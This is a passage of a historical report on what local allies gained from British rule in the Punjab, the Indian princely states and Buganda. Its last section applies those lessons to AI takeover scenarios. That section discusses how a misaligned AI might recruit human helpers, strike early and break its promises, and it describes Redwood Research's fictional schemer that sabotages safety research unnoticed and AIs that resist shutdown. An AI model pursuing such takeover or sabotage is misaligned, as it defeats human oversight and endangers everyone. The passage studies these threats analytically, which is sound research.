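The Punjab's soldiers gained land, which was a more durable reward than wages. From 1885 the government dug canals through dry country in the western Punjab and settled farmers there. Ali explains in *The Punjab Canal Colonies, 1885-1940* that the land belonged to the Crown, so British officials decided who received it.

Soldiers were not at first the main beneficiaries of the Punjab's canal colonies. According to Dawn's *Canal colonisation in the Punjab*, one early colony gave military pensioners about 2,000 acres, while retired civil officials received 5,000 and the government auctioned 12,000. The pensioners' share grew in later colonies. The largest colony, on the lower Chenab river, covered more than two million acres.

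The indirect gain was probably larger. Dawn notes that the army recruited heavily from the castes that officials chose as settlers in the central Punjab. Many of these families were already prosperous, and the grants strengthened them while the landless poor lost ground. The Punjabis who benefited most from being useful allies to the British were therefore those who were already well off.

In 1906–07 the government found that land was harder to take back than an allowance. The Punjab's legislature passed a bill that would have tightened official control over settlers on the Chenab and over who could inherit their farms. Farmers held large protests, and agitators appealed to Sikh soldiers. Lord Kitchener, the commander-in-chief, worried about the effect on his regiments. The government deported two protest leaders, Lajpat Rai and Ajit Singh, but in May 1907 the viceroy, Lord Minto, vetoed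 the bill.

Minto acted partly out of fear for the army and partly because he had doubts about the bill itself. Even so, this comes closer to passing the third test than any change in sepoys' pay, because the government dropped a measure that its soldiers' families opposed, partly because of how the soldiers might react. Talbot writes that the need to keep order in the recruiting districts profoundly affected British policy in the Punjab generally.

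The reforms after 1857 were meant to keep Britain from again depending so heavily on one group of soldiers. The European share of the army stayed high, which was a costly way to avoid relying on sepoys. But convenience and fear of Russia led the British to once again concentrate recruitment increasingly in a single province, Punjab. The Punjabis had gained their position by helping to defeat the Bengal sepoys, and by 1907 they had some of the leverage the sepoys had once held, along with land the sepoys had never received.

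## Rulers with treaties: Indian princes and the kingdom of Buganda, 1858–1971

India's princes and the kings of Buganda, in East Africa, are the strongest candidates for allies who won lasting terms. Unlike the Punjabi soldiers, who received canal land at officials' discretion, they had written agreements with Britain, and they kept their own courts, revenues and councils under British rule. When Britain left India in 1947, 565 princely states still covered about two-fifths of the country and held nearly a quarter of its people. Buganda kept its king until 1966.

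### What a treaty was worth before 1857

The first British envoys came to Indian courts seeking favor. In the late eighteenth century, the court of Hyderabad, a large southern state, saw them as possible clients or, at best, hired help, according to *Cooperation and Empire* by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues. The envoys had to follow the court's diplomatic customs, and the Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, would cooperate only if the British gave him troops to use against his Indian rivals.

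Subsidiary alliances, as the British called them, gradually reversed the relationship between the East India Company and the princes, who came to depend on it. The Company stationed troops in a prince's territory at his expense. This made him safer from his neighbours but gave him less reason to keep his own army. If he fell behind with the payments, the Company took land instead, which reduced the revenue he had left to pay with.

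Oudh, the kingdom many sepoys came from, became the East India Company's ally in 1765. In 1801 the governor-general, Lord Wellesley, made its ruler disband most of his army and hand over about half his territory in place of the subsidy he paid for Company troops. Oudh stayed loyal and lent the Company large sums for its war with Nepal in 1814–16. In 1856 the Company annexed the rest of the kingdom, saying that the king governed badly. He refused to sign the kingdom away, but he did not fight.

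Other states disappeared because their rulers had no sons. Hindu law let a childless man adopt an heir, but Lord Dalhousie, governor-general from 1848 to 1856, held that an adopted son could not inherit a dependent state without the Company's consent, which he usually refused. He annexed Satara in 1848 and Jhansi and Nagpur a few years later. The rulers of Jhansi had been reliable allies, and the last of them adopted a boy the day before he died in 1853. His widow, Lakshmibai, appealed, citing the family's treaty and record of loyalty, but lost. In 1857–58 she became one of the best-known leaders of the revolt.

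### The promise of 1858

Most princes stayed out of the revolt, and several helped to defeat it. The Sikh rulers of Patiala, Jind and Nabha kept the road from the Punjab to Delhi open and sent men to the siege. Salar Jung, the Nizam's minister, kept Hyderabad, the largest state in India, from joining the rebels. Canning later compared such states to a breakwater, without which the revolt would have swept over the British in one great wave.

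Queen Victoria's Proclamation of 1858, which Milestone Documents' *Queen Victoria* calls "essentially a diplomatic document", was written to reassure Indians about the change of government. In it, the Queen told the princes that the Crown accepted all their treaties with the East India Company and would scrupulously maintain them. She added, "We desire no extension of our present territorial possessions."

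In the early 1860s Canning issued certificates to well over a hundred rulers, promising that Britain would recognise the sons they adopted as heirs. The promise held as long as a ruler's family was loyal to the Crown and kept to its treaties.

Annexing states whose rulers died without a natural heir was a deliberate British policy, and one of Dalhousie's proudest, but Britain abandoned it for good. The princes' guarantee is therefore the clearest case so far of an ally passing the third test, whether its usefulness stopped the conqueror from doing something he wanted to do. Britain kept its specific promise to the princes and annexed no major Indian state between 1858 and 1947, but its general statement about territory did not stop it from taking what was left of the independent kingdom of Burma in 1886.

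The British rewarded loyal princes partly out of gratitude, but probably also to prevent another revolt. Annexation had made dangerous enemies, such as Lakshmibai, and the British rewarded some of these enemies too. In 1856 officials in Oudh had taken many villages from the *taluqdars*, the great landlords, and given them to smaller proprietors. Most of the taluqdars joined the revolt of 1857. Canning first declared nearly all the land of Oudh confiscated, then gave most of the taluqdars back their estates, including many of the villages they had lost in 1856, in return for submission. These former rebels gained about as much as the loyal princes.

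Britain kept the guarantee in some hard cases. It had run the southern state of Mysore itself since 1831, and many officials expected to keep it when the old maharaja died. He adopted a son in 1865. The government in India at first refused to recognise the boy as heir to the state, but London overruled it, and in 1881 Britain handed Mysore back to him. In 1875 Britain deposed the ruler of Baroda for misgovernment, after the judges had divided at his trial for trying to poison the British Resident. Twenty years earlier, Britain would probably have annexed Baroda. Instead, the previous ruler's widow adopted a boy from a distant branch of the family, and he reigned until 1939.

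### Kept on the throne, kept under control

In both cases Britain decided who ruled. A Resident, or in smaller states a political agent, represented the government at each important court, and his advice was hard to refuse. He could supervise an heir's education, run the state while the heir was a child, and press a prince to change his chief minister. The princes could not make war, and they could deal with foreign powers and with each other only through the British.

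The government also kept territory it wanted from its allies. It held the Maharaja of Gwalior's fortress until 1886. In 1853 the Company had taken over Berar, Hyderabad's rich cotton province, to pay for troops stationed with the Nizam. After the revolt Britain cancelled his debt and returned some other districts, but Salar Jung spent years asking for Berar without success. In 1902 the viceroy, Lord Curzon, obtained it on a perpetual lease. When a later Nizam reopened the question, the viceroy, Lord Reading, told him in 1926 that no Indian ruler could claim to negotiate with Britain on an equal footing, though a century and a half earlier British envoys had hoped to become the Nizam's clients.

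The guarantees mainly benefited the ruling families. British protection made it harder for rivals or subjects to overthrow a prince. Some rulers used this security well, and Mysore and Baroda became known for their schools and industry. But subjects of a bad ruler had to hope that the British Resident would object.

### Accession, merger and the end of the pensions

Britain kept its promise not to annex the princes' states, but its promise to maintain their treaties was of little use once it left India. The Indian Independence Act of 1947 ended the treaties along with Britain's authority over the princes, although the princes had not broken their side of the bargain. The British government also made clear that it would not accept their states as separate dominions.

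The new Indian government then made a series of demands, each easier to accept than to resist. In the summer of 1947 it asked the princes to give up only defence, foreign affairs and communications, which they had not controlled under the British either. Nearly all had agreed by 15 August. Over the next two years the government persuaded or pressed them to merge their states with neighbouring provinces or with each other. Hyderabad held out for independence, and the Indian army took it in September 1948. Some of the leading princes became *rajpramukhs*, governors of the new unions of states, until India abolished the post in 1956.

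The government promised the princes tax-free pensions, called *privy purses*, and their titles in return for merging their states. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister who had negotiated the mergers, had both promises written into the constitution of 1950. He argued that the purses were a small price for a peaceful settlement. But he died that December, and the government no longer needed anything from the princes.

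In 1970 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, proposed a bill to end the princes' purses. It narrowly failed in the upper house, so the president issued an order withdrawing recognition from all the princes at once. They sued, with the heir to Gwalior as the lead petitioner, and in December the Supreme Court struck the order down. The princes briefly had an independent court to enforce an old promise, which most of the allies described earlier in this report had lacked. Gandhi then won a large majority in the 1971 election, and that December Parliament amended the constitution to remove the guarantee of the purses.

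Patel's promise lasted a little over twenty years, while Britain's lasted almost ninety, partly because Britain continued to need the princes. They supplied troops in both world wars and money for the first, and from the 1920s they were a useful conservative counterweight to the nationalists who wanted Britain to leave.

### Buganda's road to the Agreement of 1900

Buganda, on the northern shore of Lake Victoria, had been a centralised kingdom for centuries before the British came. In 1888 a coup drove out its king, or *Kabaka*, Mwanga, and started a civil war between religious parties. *Elite African Political Craft in Buganda* (FitzSimons 2013) follows a group of young Christian chiefs, exiled to a frontier region near Kabula, who agreed to put Mwanga back on his throne in return for the kingdom's leading offices. One of them, Apolo Kagwa, was prime minister from 1889 to 1926. The chiefs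 had therefore bargained with Mwanga over military help before they did so with the British, whose chartered company signed its first treaty with Buganda in 1890.

Britain made Buganda a protectorate in 1894 and had very few soldiers there. When Colonel Henry Colvile invaded Bunyoro, Buganda's old rival to the north-west, in the winter of 1893–94, most of his army was Ganda, perhaps 15,000 warriors alongside a few hundred Sudanese soldiers in British pay. Colvile rewarded Buganda with a large area of southern Bunyoro. In 1897 Mwanga, Buganda's king, rebelled against the British. Kagwa and his allies sided with the British, and Mwanga's infant son, Daudi Chwa, replaced him. Later that year many of the Sudanese soldiers mutinied over pay and constant campaigning, and the British, like the Company forty years earlier, had to find other men to fight them. Ganda warriors helped to contain the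 mutiny until troops arrived from India. In 1899 a Ganda general, Semei Kakungulu, captured Bunyoro's king, Kabalega.

That December Sir Harry Johnston arrived as special commissioner to cut the cost of running the protectorate. He expected to reach an agreement with the chiefs in a few days, but according to The Citizen Report's *The 1900 Buganda Agreement* (2022), the talks took more than two months. The chiefs questioned every part of his proposals, and several meetings were stormy.

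A treaty from the 1890s also helped the chiefs. The government in Uganda believed that the treaty entitled it to all of Buganda's tax revenue, but the Foreign Office doubted this and told the Treasury that only customs duties belonged to the protecting power. Johnston therefore needed the chiefs' consent to a new tax, and he counted getting it among his greatest achievements.

Under the Agreement of 10 March 1900, reproduced in full in BlackPast's *(1900) The Uganda Agreement*, Buganda kept its king (the Kabaka), three ministers, law courts and county chiefs. The Ganda paid 3 rupees a year on each hut and 3 on each gun. Britain could not impose further internal taxes without the consent of the Kabaka, who had to follow the majority in his council, the *Lukiko*. Laws for the whole protectorate applied in Buganda only where they did not conflict with the Agreement. The Agreement's list of Buganda's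 counties included Buyaga and Bugangadzi, both in territory taken from Bunyoro.

Land was the hardest question. Johnston had wanted all waste and uncultivated land for the Crown, and the chiefs made him settle for part of it:

| Who received land | Square miles |
|---|---|
| The Crown (9,000 of waste and uncultivated land, 1,500 of forest, 50 of government stations) | 10,550 |
| A thousand chiefs and private landowners | 8,000 |
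| The Kabaka and the royal family | 498 |
| Twenty county chiefs | 320 |
| The three regents | 96 |
| Missionary societies | 92 |
| The Muslim leader Mbogo and his followers, and the chief of Koki | 44 |

Johnston did not get all the land he had asked for, but he boasted that the Crown now had more than half the kingdom, up from only 50 square miles. The chiefs also gained private estates, which became known as *mailo*, from the English "mile". According to Daily Monitor's *How 1900 Buganda Agreement changed land ownership*, all land had until then belonged to the Kabaka, and the royal family and chiefs now received it both as holders of office and as individuals.

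Some terms favoured Britain. A new Kabaka, the ministers and the county chiefs all needed British approval, and the Kabaka had to follow British advice on the council's resolutions. If the Ganda paid too little tax or pursued a "distinctly disloyal" policy, Britain would no longer be bound by the agreement. The English text prevailed over the Luganda one. The document's legal standing was also weak. The Citizen Report summarises the usual view among lawyers, that Britain's power in a colonial protectorate was absolute and agreements with its chiefs were not treaties in international law.

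### Who gained inside Buganda

Kagwa, Stanislas Mugwanya and Zakaria Kizito governed as regents for the three-year-old Kabaka and signed the Agreement on his behalf. Each received 16 square miles of private land, another 16 that went with his office, and £400 a year. Britain also paid them a total of £600, half of it to Kagwa, for giving up control of the Crown's land, and put £500 in trust for the Kabaka. The council, which they led, decided who would share in the 8,000 square miles.

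The land they gave up included plots that peasants (*bakopi*) had occupied without a grant from the king or a chief. Peasants elsewhere became tenants on private estates. A chief had formerly held his land only as long as the king allowed, and he needed followers, who could move to a better chief. A landowner could now collect rent whether or not he looked after his tenants. FitzSimons finds that living standards rose as cotton spread, but that inequality grew and chiefs' customary obligations to their peasants broke down.

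Clan leaders who had lost ancestral land organised against Kagwa in the 1920s under the county chief Joswa Kate, who had been in exile with him. Kagwa had lost the support of many Ganda, and then of British officials, by the time he left office in 1926 after thirty-seven years. In the late 1920s the British capped the rents landowners could charge, and the chiefs could not prevent it.

FitzSimons argues that Kagwa's generation, rather than the colonial administration, directed Buganda's politics throughout this period, including the making of the Agreement. He credits them with limited but real autonomy, while calling some of them "rapacious, disingenuous and unprincipled". His claim fits the two months of bargaining well, but the chiefs would hardly have given the Crown 10,550 square miles if they had been directing events. They had bargaining power because Britain had just fought a war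 against its own soldiers with their help and could not easily have fought them as well.

The 1900 Agreement, often called Buganda's charter of rights or its Magna Carta (*The legal aspects of the 1900 Buganda agreement revisited*, 1987), remained in force for fifty-five years. The arrangement resembled that of noblemen in Tlaxcala, who also kept office and rents under a distant monarch and had to collect that monarch's taxes.

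### The king's exile and return

In June 1953 the colonial secretary, Oliver Lyttelton, mentioned in a speech that Britain might one day join its East African territories in a federation. Many Ganda feared that white settlers in Kenya would dominate it. The Kabaka, Mutesa II, asked for a guarantee against federation and then for Buganda's separate independence. The governor, Sir Andrew Cohen, promised that Britain would not impose a federation against local opinion, but he wanted Buganda to be part of a single, self-governing Uganda. When Mutesa refused to cooperate, Cohen withdrew recognition from him under the Agreement and on 30 November put him on a plane to London.

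The government said the decision was final, but the Ganda made it unworkable. The Lukiko would not elect another Kabaka, and without one the kingdom's government could not function properly under the Agreement. Mutesa had not been especially popular, but exile made him a hero. His subjects also went to court, and in November 1954 Uganda's High Court held that Cohen had relied on the wrong article. Talks led by the historian Sir Keith Hancock produced a compromise, and Mutesa came home on 17 October 1955. The next day he and Cohen signed a new treaty, the Uganda Protectorate's *Buganda Agreement* (1955).

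Britain had exiled King Mutesa, declared that he would never return, and brought him back within two years. No other ally in this history forced the reversal of so public a decision without an armed rising. The Ganda succeeded because they stayed united and refused to provide another legitimate Kabaka, which only they could do. The sepoys had neither advantage. Yet Britain also got much of what it wanted. Mutesa returned as a constitutional monarch whose ministers answered to the Lukiko, and Buganda agreed to send members to the protectorate's legislature. The Lukiko's politicians probably gained more than he did.

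### The end of the kingdom

Uganda became independent in October 1962 with Buganda as a federal kingdom inside it. Buganda's party, Kabaka Yekka ("the king alone"), helped Milton Obote, a northerner, to become prime minister, and in 1963 Mutesa became Uganda's first president. But Buganda had lost its British patron and was now a minority in the new country. Its leaders kept using the methods that had worked before. Nsibambi describes how Buganda and the central government each used the courts to seek financial and political advantage from the complicated 1962 constitution, and traces Buganda's faith in litigation to the Agreement of 1900.

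Buganda first lost the territory that Colvile had given it. Bunyoro had never accepted the transfer, and its people had protested against Ganda chiefs since 1907. Britain refused for decades to move the border, and at independence it left the question to the new government. In November 1964 the voters of Buyaga and Bugangadzi chose by a large majority to return to Bunyoro. Buganda had held them for seventy years, longer than most allies kept their gains, but Britain, which had granted them, was no longer there to defend Buganda's claim.

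By then Obote no longer needed Buganda's party, because enough opposition members had joined his own. In February 1966 he suspended the constitution and then removed Mutesa as president. In May the Lukiko told the central government to leave Buganda's soil. On 24 May the army, under Idi Amin, stormed the palace, and Mutesa fled to Britain, where he died in 1969. The 1967 constitution abolished the kingdoms.

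The private estates outlasted the kingdom's self-government, as the first section suggested they might. Amin's government turned them into leases in 1975, but the constitution of 1995 restored mailo ownership, and descendants of the chiefs of 1900 still hold some of the land. The kingdom returned in 1993, but only as a cultural institution without political power.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

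Robinson, a British historian who had served in the colonies, tried to explain cases like these with a single theory in his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*. He asked how a handful of European governors had managed such varied societies in Africa and Asia, and how quite small nationalist elites later persuaded them to leave. His answer to both questions was collaboration. According to *Informal Empire*, he argued that collaboration made empire workable both where Europeans ruled and where they only had influence.

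Robinson argued, roughly, that Europeans would not pay for enough soldiers and officials to rule by force alone, so they needed local people with authority of their own, whom he called mediators. A mediator had to give the Europeans enough revenue, labour or order to be worth supporting, and bring his own people enough to keep their obedience. If the Europeans demanded too much, he lost his following and became useless to them. In Robinson's view, the terms of these bargains therefore limited what an empire could do, and an empire ended when its rulers ran out of people willing to make such bargains or when its opponents could offer mediators better ones.

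The theory fits Buganda well. Johnston could not afford to govern without the chiefs, and they obtained land and a veto on new taxes. Kagwa's career ended when he lost the support of first one side and then the other. In 1953 Mutesa faced the mediator's dilemma, fearing that his people would see him as Cohen's instrument. Once he sided with them, Britain found nobody to replace him. The theory's account of the end fits less well, since Buganda and Britain had repaired their bargain seven years before Britain left.

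Robinson's theory has more trouble explaining the princes. Their bargain limited British rule by halting annexation, but it never broke down, and most of them would gladly have kept the British. Robinson could reply that the collaborators who mattered by the 1940s were Indian officials, soldiers and politicians, and that Britain left because it could no longer rely on them. That explains 1947 well, but it also makes the theory difficult to refute, because whenever an empire ends, some group will have stopped cooperating.

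Bührer and colleagues accept his central point but object that he drew too sharp a line between colonisers and colonised and focused too much on elites. They also stress that colonial states usually tried to enforce cooperation by violence when it failed, and that Europeans often extracted signed consent to show their rivals and their own governments. Events in Buganda support this, since the chiefs who signed in 1900 had seen Britain depose Mwanga in 1897 and exile both him and Kabalega in 1899. Still, Bührer and colleagues think the colonial state was weak enough to leave local people room to manoeuvre in all but extreme situations.

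Their point about elites is the strongest objection to the idea that bargains limited empire, because a limit could protect only the people who made the bargain. They give the example of Ghulam Husain Khan, an official who entered British service in the 1770s although he believed that the Company was draining Bengal of its wealth, harming nobles and common people alike. Kagwa's case was less stark, since he won a limit on taxes for the whole kingdom. But the peasants who paid the hut tax, and now rent as well, took no part in the talks with Johnston.

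## What human collaborators could extract from a misaligned AI: the debate, 2020–2026

Robinson wanted to know how a few Europeans had governed so many people. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether an AI could take over the world from a similarly small start. He was answering people who thought it would need god-like technology, or more strength than the rest of the world combined.

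### Three conquests as a precedent

Kokotajlo's cases were Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso, a Portuguese commander, seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand Europeans, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. All three men had a modest lead in technology over far larger powers, and had to deal with rivals among their own countrymen. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with slightly better weapons and strategy can occasionally conquer a great deal very quickly, and that a small AI might do so too.

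He called Afonso's local allies "crucial to his success" and thought the same was true of the other conquerors' allies. This led him to imagine an AI takeover as a war between people, with AI advisers on one side, rather than the more familiar war between people and robots. The side with the advisers wins, but the advisers end up as the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down those who do not. He developed the idea that June in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, where he described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror starts small, persuades people to obey him, and gains allies for the next battle with each victory.

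Kokotajlo said little about what the allies got. He wrote that the Spanish later betrayed them in violation of signed treaties. That is too simple for Tlaxcala, which the Crown kept out of encomienda for nearly three centuries while collecting the maize tribute it had promised to waive. He did not discuss what an AI's human helpers could ask for.

### Objections to the history

Kokotajlo admitted that he was not a historian, and he had relied mainly on Wikipedia. Two early critics, Lucy.ea8 and Matthew Barnett, objected that he had neglected disease. He added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three history books.

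Before starting one of them, a 1,400-page nineteenth-century account of Mexico and Peru, he posted his predictions in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, and he later scored them. He had been 80% confident that he would conclude Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the smallpox epidemic. He did reach that conclusion, and thought the chance might even have exceeded 50%, because Cortés had ruled through the captive Moctezuma for months before smallpox arrived and the disease also killed Cortés's Tlaxcaltec allies. The test was weak because he judged his own forecasts and the criteria were vague, as one reader pointed out.

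One of his failed predictions matters more for allies. He had expected, with 60% confidence, to find evidence that disease later helped the Spaniards keep control, but he could not remember finding any. Oudijk and Restall describe how the allied armies shrank after 1521. This is such evidence, because it left allies less able to enforce what they were owed.

Another reader objected to calling these events conquests. He argued that Cortés and Pizarro had destroyed fairly new and very unpopular empires with the help of local people, had gained nothing like full control, and did much worse against the Maya, who were already divided and therefore more resilient. Kokotajlo replied that control can come slowly and still be inevitable, and that the important question is how long the conquered have before they can no longer drive the invaders out.

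That is also the period in which an ally can bargain. Tlaxcala's lasted about a year. Nobody knows how long it would last with an AI, and Kokotajlo worried that it might be very short.

In the discussion of the talk, one participant pointed out that the Spaniards at first left local elites in charge, partly because the Spaniards did not speak the local languages. This fits Robinson's theory of mediators, but an AI that could speak every language and talk to millions of people at once would have much less use for nobles to pass on its orders.

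### Why an AI might need people

The argument that human collaborators would have leverage depends on an AI acting before it is strong enough to win without them. Cortés defied his own superiors to attack when he did, and another Spaniard might have conquered the Aztecs first if he had waited. Later versions of the analogy give an AI the same motive. If several AIs are growing stronger and each expects to lose out to the others, one of them may strike early to seize data centres and other lightly defended resources, and human support would let it do so sooner.

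Such an AI might want people to keep its machines running, sign contracts, guard buildings, pass on secrets or stay neutral. Some of this help would be hard to replace for a while, which would give the people providing it leverage in the sense used for Tlaxcala. What could they gain with that leverage, and would they keep those gains once the AI could replace them?

In Kokotajlo's account, many human collaborators would gain nothing because they would never ask for anything. Unlike the Tlaxcaltecs, who knew they were dealing with a foreign power, a government that takes military advice from an AI would see the AI as its tool and the war as its own. It would be pleased with its rival's defeat and see no reason to negotiate with the AI.

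People who knew they were helping the AI would have less reason to join than many indigenous allies had. Tlaxcala gained from the fall of the Aztecs whether or not Cortés kept his word. Most people would lose from the defeat of humanity, so they could gain only if the AI kept its promises. The exception would be people who hated a particular government more than they feared the AI, so the AI could recruit them by offering less.

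### Being needed afterwards

Indigenous allies kept their gains longest when the conquerors still had a use for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) applies a similar idea to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well only because they depend on human participation. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers. If AIs do the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens.

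In this account, people can lose power without any AI seizing it or breaking a promise. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that do not, and the winners use their money to influence politics and culture in their favour. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people remain comfortable but decide less and less, from a worse one, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

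As a rough measure of how much the economy still needs people, they note that payments to labour have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70%. These figures describe the whole economy, and an AI planning a takeover might need far fewer people, or only certain kinds of people. But the figures show that the economy still depended on people when the paper appeared.

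*Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) questions the assumption in such gradual scenarios that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. The objection is serious because people who see their influence shrinking may strike, vote or legislate while they still have some, and Kulveit and colleagues have to show why these efforts would fail. They argue that the pressures reinforce each other, so a government trying to protect workers would face companies with growing power over the government. That could happen, but the Ganda were also losing ground to a much stronger power in 1953, and they still forced it to bring back their king.

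In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein make the best argument that people would stay useful. They consider AIs that are somewhat misaligned, can plan strategically and have moderate power, and they think people could trade with such AIs for much longer than many expect. Even if an AI becomes better than people at every valuable task, its time may be so valuable that it benefits from leaving the less valuable tasks to people. Economists call this comparative advantage.

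Suppose, for example, that in an hour one copy of an AI can do 100 units of research or 10 units of machine maintenance, while a person can do 1 unit of research or 2 of maintenance. An hour of maintenance by the person saves the AI a fifth of an hour, enough for 20 units of research. The AI could give the person anything worth less than that and still come out ahead.

The calculation changes if the AI can take the resources a person lives on. Suppose the land and electricity that support one person for an hour could run another copy of the AI for half an hour. The AI would gain the 50 units of research that copy would do and lose only the 20 that the person's help was worth. Comparative advantage shows that the AI does better by trading with a person than by going without his work, but replacing him could be better still, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AIs to compete with people for these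 resources.

An AI could also replace people much faster than any conqueror replaced his allies. The East India Company needed years to replace the high-caste sepoys in its Bengal army with Punjabis and Gurkhas. Training a human expert takes years, but an AI that has learned a task can copy itself for the cost of computing power. Physical work would probably take longest to replace, since it needs robots as well as software.

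### No court above the winner

Tlaxcala could appeal to the king against settlers, and the Indian princes briefly had a Supreme Court that would enforce a promise against the government. Salib and Goldstein explain why neither side in a settlement between humanity and AIs would have such an authority to turn to. They want AIs to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue, but they do not think the two sides could simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue."

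A human helper's contract with a misaligned AI has the same defect. The courts that could enforce it belong to the side the helper betrayed, so they would probably refuse if the AI lost. If the AI won, it could ignore them.

Salib and Goldstein propose many small exchanges instead. They argue that under present law, an AI company has every reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has every reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by striking first whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Small contracts would change these incentives. People might supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, for example, and each such exchange would make continued peace more valuable. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish it.

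How well this protects people depends on what they can still supply. Suppose trade with them is worth 5 a year to an AI, and it could seize everything they have for a single gain of 60. Trade is better for the AI if it will last more than twelve years. If automation cuts the value of trade to 1 a year, it has to last more than sixty years. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to grow enormously, which would favour peace, but the AI might be able to get most of that growth without people. It could also trade while it is weak and seize everything once it is strong. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways.

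Another AI might protect human collaborators better than a court could. If two AIs remained roughly equal, each could shelter people whom the other had cheated, as Britain and France each made it riskier for the other to mistreat the Haudenosaunee. This protection would last as long as the balance did. The Haudenosaunee lost theirs in 1760 by helping Britain defeat France.

### Could helpers revolt?

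An AI's helpers would probably be scattered individuals who did not know about each other, without the unity that brought the Kabaka home. Before a takeover, any one of them might be able to expose the plan or turn off a machine, so the AI would have good reason to treat that person well. Afterwards, exposing the plan would no longer threaten the AI, and turning off one machine among many would make little difference.

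Kulveit and colleagues think revolt in general might lose its force. Even governments that committed terrible crimes relied on people, and those that could not meet their people's basic needs eventually collapsed. That limit would disappear if AIs replaced soldiers, officials and workers. They add that AI may give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for people to organise. Colonial rulers also tried to keep their subjects divided, but Sir Charles Wood had to do it by choosing where each regiment recruited.

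A country would have more bargaining power than an individual because it might control power stations, chip factories or an army, and it could ask to keep them as a condition of helping the AI. By Fearon's reasoning about rising powers, agreeing to this would make the AI's promise easier to believe, but an AI that expected to break the promise would not want to agree.

### The case for hope

A victorious AI might need only a tiny share of its resources to reward its loyal helpers. Most people want a house, safety, good health and a future for their children, and an AI in control of the world's resources could easily give these to every helper. In a comment on *Making deals with early schemers*, an article about paying AIs, one reader calls it "super cheap" to buy off a party with limited wants, as a share of everything the future holds. He meant AIs, but the argument works at least as well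 for people.

The Crown honoured its tax reduction at Ciudad Vieja, which cost it little, and this is some evidence that a misaligned AI would keep promises that took few of its resources. But the pensions of India's princes also cost little by 1971, and Parliament abolished them anyway. Someone who would save little by breaking a promise still needs some other reason to keep it. An AI that wanted as much as possible of something, without limit, would count even a tiny reserve for its helpers as a loss.

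What a helper receives therefore depends on whether the AI has some reason, however weak, to be generous. It might, since developers train current systems on human writing, and *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later reply to the article on early schemers, describes these systems as somewhat human-like and broadly decent. A misaligned successor could keep some of that decency, but a helper would be relying on the AI's character, and misalignment is a defect in that character.

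Human helpers could demand more if AIs competed for their help. If two AIs needed the same power company, it could ask each what it would pay. The Seneca were in a similar position in 1757, when they got a smith and a trader while doing little of the fighting. Being courted by rival AIs is probably the best position human helpers could hope for, and they would receive some of the payment before anyone had won.

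Kokotajlo doubted that divisions among AIs would help people much. He noted that the Spaniards split the locals into factions and came to dominate them even while fighting among themselves, and he expected AIs to be good at coordinating despite competing fiercely. The history of Peru supports his view, since the Huanca supplied Spanish armies through the conquerors' civil wars and kept paying tribute afterwards.

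Helpers would also have to compete with each other. Cortés could find only a few states able to send him 20,000 men, while thousands of people may have the password or the keys that an AI wants. If any of them will do, the AI can choose whoever asks for the least. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* compares a related choice with that of a person in a besieged city who considers betraying it to the army outside, and notes that such traitors have a mixed record of being rewarded. It calls the analogy potentially dubious, but the besieger's reasoning is much like the AI's, since he needs only one person to open a gate and does not need that person once he is inside.

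An AI might also keep its word to protect its reputation. This argument is strongest if the takeover happens in stages, as in Kokotajlo's model, because an AI that cheated its helpers in one country would find it harder to recruit in the next. Britain learned something like this when it annexed a loyal ally's state after his death, which led his widow to become a leader of the revolt.

Reputation gives the AI a reason to reward its helpers only while it expects to need more recruits. If the helpers of the last stage can see that they are the last, they should expect nothing. Helpers of the stage before should then worry too, since the only people left to recruit would expect nothing anyway. Nobody would know exactly which stage was the last, though, and this uncertainty might keep the AI's promises credible for some time. Other AIs might also be watching, but they would learn more from how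 the winner treated AIs than from how it treated people. A conqueror can also gain from a reputation for cruelty to those who refuse him, because people would then help him for less.

### Promises between people and AIs

Most recent work on bargains with misaligned AIs concerns the opposite case, in which people are stronger and an AI helps them. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris set out the idea for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in June 2025. They use "schemer" to mean an AI that conspires against its makers while appearing to cooperate. An early schemer is too weak to have more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and its makers will soon replace it with a more capable AI.

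Redwood Research illustrates this with two fictional models. In March 2028, CoCo-Q sabotages safety research when it can do so unnoticed, but never tries to take over. Its successor, CoCo-R, does take over. Redwood argues that the company could have avoided the takeover by paying CoCo-Q to demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage and reveal the security holes it knew about. The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests, and most of it would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had done its part.

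An early scheming AI is in much the same position as an indigenous ally. It is useful now, will be easy to replace later, and has to decide whether a stronger party will honor a deal. Stastny and his colleagues draw on Fearon's theory of war and identify credible commitment as the main obstacle to such deals. They suggest starting with payments that people can make immediately, building a record of kept promises, and writing the arrangements into law as far as possible. Nardo (2025) took up the same problem six days later in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*.

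A misaligned AI may also be unable to tell whether an offer is real. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as "in a very vulnerable epistemic position", because people control so much of what the AIs see and remember. A company could offer a fake deal to find out which of its models were disloyal.

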